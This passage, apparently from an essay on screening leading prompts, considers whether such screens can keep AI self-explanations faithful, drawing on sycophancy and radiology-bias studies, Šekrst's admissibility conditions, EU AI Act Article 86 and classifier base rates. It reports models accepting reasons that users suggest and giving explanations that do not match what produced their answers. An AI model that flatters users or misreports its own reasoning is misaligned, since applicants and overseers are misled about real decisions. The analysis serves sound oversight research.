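The two-step version probably worked better because the answering model received the question instead of the user's statement. A screen should therefore replace a leading prompt rather than add a neutral one after it.

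Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, while the plain instruction cut them by a factor of about 2 on the same prompts. A screen that just deleted phrases such as "I think" would leave most of the problem.

Plain instructions can also fail or overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on cases in which the user was one of two parties. Telling Qwen2.5-7B not to be sycophantic hardly reduced its bias towards the user, and the same instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user.

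Dubois and colleagues tested only prompts that opened a conversation, so their experiment didn't cover explanations of earlier answers. They also warn that rewriting could subtly alter what a user means. Their rewriting instruction would leave the climate question unchanged, because they told the model to repeat anything that was already a question. It would turn "I believe you were guessing from the climate" into something like "Were you guessing from the climate?" The user would sound less convinced, but the question would still suggest a reason that the model could accept. A screen for self-explanations has to remove the suggested reason, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

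### Warning the model about misleading cues

Another approach leaves the user's wording alone and warns the model about it. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 10 models by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. The models answered 400 questions in the style of a radiology exam, half of them with images. The researchers also asked each question with three kinds of misleading remark:

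| | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading remark | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident statement in the manner of an expert | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint that the more sophisticated answer was better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the questions with images, the models scored below 25%, so the remarks were probably leading them to particular wrong answers.

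The researchers tried two remedies. One was a "bias audit", an instruction to identify and ignore misleading cues before answering. The other was a worked example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer, with an instruction to avoid the same error. The audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on questions with images. The worked example raised it by 4.0 and 24.9 points, respectively.

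Neither remedy fully restored accuracy. If the gains are averages over the three kinds of remark, the audit recovered about 47% of the lost accuracy on text questions and 37% on questions with images, while the worked example recovered about 34% and 58%. An earlier benchmark, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, also found that its remedies only partly offset the effect of biased prompts.

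The radiology study measured answers, not explanations of earlier answers, and the misleading remark came with the question. An audit may be harder to apply to an explanation, because a model that has to disregard misleading cues in "You were mostly guessing from the climate" must first decide whether that remark is misleading or accurately describes what it did.

### Šekrst's conditions for admitting a report

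An organisation could also accept any prompt and screen the reply instead. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes three conditions that a model's report about its inner states, such as "I am not conscious," must meet before anyone uses it as evidence. Borrowing a term from the courtroom, Šekrst calls a report that fails any of them inadmissible:

1. Frame invariance. The content of the report stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing what it asks, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite.
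2. Self-specificity. The word "I" refers to the system that is producing the report, under all of those wordings.
3. Provenance. Either no stage of training selected texts that made this kind of statement the model's default reply, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state. To demonstrate that, researchers have to identify the state by some means other than the report, then change it while keeping the prompt the same and see the report change.

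Šekrst tested small open models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. One version of OLMo 2 denied having an inner life in 58.8% of its replies to plain questions, and in 92.0% when the prompt had already stated that it had none. The model therefore failed the first condition. None of the study's reports met all three conditions, whether the model affirmed or denied being conscious. Larger commercial models might do better or worse.

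Frame invariance can also be used to test the reasons a model gives, and branches with opposing suggestions already check for it. For reasons, though, the condition must be looser. A model can base a diagnosis on both age and cholesterol and truthfully name whichever one the user asks about, whereas it can't truthfully say both that it is conscious and that it isn't. An explanation should therefore fail only if it contradicts the one given to a neutral prompt, not if it adds to it. A false explanation can be just as stable as a true one, so passing doesn't show that an explanation is true.

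Judging self-specificity requires records of what produced the earlier answer. "I compared the latitudes" is about the right system if the same model gave that answer, but it may not be if the provider has since installed a newer version or if a developer wrote part of the reply.

The provenance condition changes most, because a counterfactual test can check a stated reason such as a patient's age, while nobody has an independent test for whether a model is conscious. Even if the model cites age mainly for the patients whose predictions depend on it, that result does not meet Šekrst's condition, which requires changing an internal state. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's experiments, which add concepts to a model's internal state, as an example, though an unreliable one in a narrow area.

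Failing the provenance condition also matters less for a stated reason than for a denial of consciousness. Šekrst would exclude a trained denial entirely, because readers will take it for testimony. But a user can try out a stated reason on new cases, so it can suggest what to test even if its origin is doubtful.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have a legal duty to explain decisions they make with AI. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, in fields including employment, education and access to essential services. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have a right to an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer (the organisation that used the system) must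 provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 doesn't specify how the deployer should obtain the explanation, so the deployer could consult logs, run counterfactual tests or ask the model. Suppose an employer's model gives a job applicant a low ranking. A manager could ask the model, "You marked her down for lack of experience, didn't you?" and send the applicant the reply. If lack of experience wasn't the reason, the employer might breach Article 86 by misdescribing the decision. But the article doesn't prohibit the manager's question, and the applicant wouldn't know that anyone had asked it.

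BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, asks the EU for guidelines on Article 86. It cites a case in which an algorithm judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The Court of Justice required the company, under EU data protection law, to explain the procedure and principles that produced the "actual" result. BEUC argues that this standard should also guide Article 86. A reason that a manager suggested to the model might not meet it, but BEUC doesn't discuss prompts.

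It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not give Article 86 a later date. But the requirements for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The section on which systems count as high-risk is also postponed, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

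Even after that date, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by 2 August 2030.

Neither Article 86 nor the draft of Federal Rule 707 screens prompts. Rule 611(c) restricts leading questions, but only those put to witnesses in court. The Ontario proposal comes closer, but it would only require parties to disclose their prompts.

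### Measuring what a screen achieves

Suppose a company tries out a classifier on 10,000 requests for self-explanations, 500 of which are leading:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not leading | 760 | 8,740 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 90% of the leading requests and correctly passes 92% of the others. But only 450 of the 1,210 requests it flags (37%) are leading. Leading requests are so rare here that a small error rate on the rest produces more false alarms than correct flags. If half of the requests had been leading, about 92% of the flags would have been correct.

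Overall accuracy is no more informative. The classifier sorts 91.9% of the requests correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 95% right.

The harm from the 760 false alarms depends on what the company does with flagged prompts. If it rejects them, 760 people have to rephrase a fair question. If it adds a neutral branch to each prompt, it pays for 760 unneeded replies, but the users lose nothing.

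None of these figures shows whether the explanations got better. For that, the company needs to know how much distortion remains:

remaining distortion = extra wrong explanations with the screen / extra wrong explanations without it

"Extra" means beyond the number that neutral requests would have produced anyway. Suppose the 450 leading requests that the classifier catches are blatant, and the model resists most of them, so they cause 90 extra wrong explanations. The 50 that it misses are subtler and cause 40. Without the screen, the total is 130. With it, the result depends on what happens to the flagged requests:

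- If the screen makes all of them fully neutral, 40 wrong explanations remain, or 31% of the distortion.
- If rewriting removes only half of their effect, 45 + 40 = 85 remain, or 65%.
- If rewriting also spoils 23 of the 760 requests that were fine to begin with, 108 remain, or 83%.

The classifier catches 90% of leading prompts in all three cases.

To measure how much distortion remains with the screen in place, a tester can send the same requests about the same saved answers with and without the screen, then use counterfactual tests to count the unsupported reasons in each set of explanations. The tester should separately count errors in what the model says about how confident it was when it answered. If the screen rejects a prompt, the tester should let the user try again and score the explanation the user finally gets.

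The tester should also count the true reasons that the screen suppresses. Some of the test prompts should come from people trying to get past the classifier.

### Limits of screening

A suggestion can come earlier in the conversation. A user might write, "Climate is a good guide to latitude," and two messages later ask neutrally why the model answered "Rome". The same suggestion could also appear in a document that the user pasted in earlier. A screen that checks only the latest message would miss both.

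Reading the whole conversation doesn't fully solve this. If the user mentioned climate before the model answered, the remark may have influenced the answer, and deleting it could hide a real cause. If the user mentioned it afterward, it can only have affected the explanation. A neutral branch that starts right after the answer handles both cases because it keeps everything that could have influenced the answer and drops everything said later.

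An ordinary-looking question can also contain a presupposition. "Which climate figures did you use?" assumes that the model used some. Wording can affect the reply even when it doesn't suggest an answer. When Šekrst asked the OLMo model "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 replies. When Šekrst also told it to answer in one word without hedging, it said no in 15 replies and yes in 9.

In Šekrst's study, the strongest influence was the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Removing it raised the share of replies in which the model claimed an inner life from 8.0% to 32.4%. A screen that checks only the user's words would never detect this change. A classifier's training data should therefore include prompts that have changed explanations in tests, not just ones that sound leading.

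Some leading questions deserve an answer. A loan applicant might ask, "You turned me down because of my postcode, didn't you?" A screen that blocked this question would protect the lender. If the screen reworded it as "What factors affected the decision?", the model might list income and debts and never mention the postcode. The best response is a counterfactual test with a different postcode, but people might not think to run one without the applicant's question.

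A fixed template can itself be leading. For example, "Which qualifications did the applicant lack?" presupposes an acceptable reason for the rejection, though it may seem neutral to the employer who wrote it. Unlike one user's careless wording, a template like this distorts every explanation in the same direction. If the rule forbids any other wording, users can't discover the problem by comparing explanations. The template's author should try several versions while holding the model's answers fixed, and let outsiders try their own.

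Even a perfect screen could only make explanations as good as those neutral prompts produce, and some of those are misleading. If the service labelled its explanations "obtained with an approved prompt", people might trust the misleading ones more than they would without the label.

### The case for and against a mandatory rule

The best argument for a mandatory rule is that the person who writes the prompt may benefit from a slanted explanation. An employer who has to explain a rejection would rather the model cite missing experience than age. The applicant sees only the explanation and can't reopen the conversation to ask a different question. Employers with something to hide are the least likely to adopt a screen voluntarily. A neutral branch also costs little compared with what a job or a loan is worth to the applicant.

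The best argument against a law is that the evidence comes from other tasks. Dubois and colleagues studied replies to opinions, and RSNA describes a test of exam answers, so lawmakers would have to assume that the results also apply to explanations of earlier answers. They would also have to define "leading", and software that applied the definition could block the applicant's question about her postcode as readily as the manager's suggestion about her experience. Companies could comply by using an approved template and then present an unfaithful explanation as official. The benefit may also shrink as models change, since Dubois and colleagues found much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in the older GPT-4o.

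These objections rule out a general ban on leading prompts for now. They are weaker against a narrower duty on deployers that use a model's self-explanation to justify a significant decision. Such a deployer would have to keep the prompt, run a neutral branch and disclose both. The law wouldn't need to define "leading", and the person affected could still ask the model anything when challenging the decision. The main weakness is that the deployer would write the neutral request, so the applicant or a regulator should be able to insist on a different wording.
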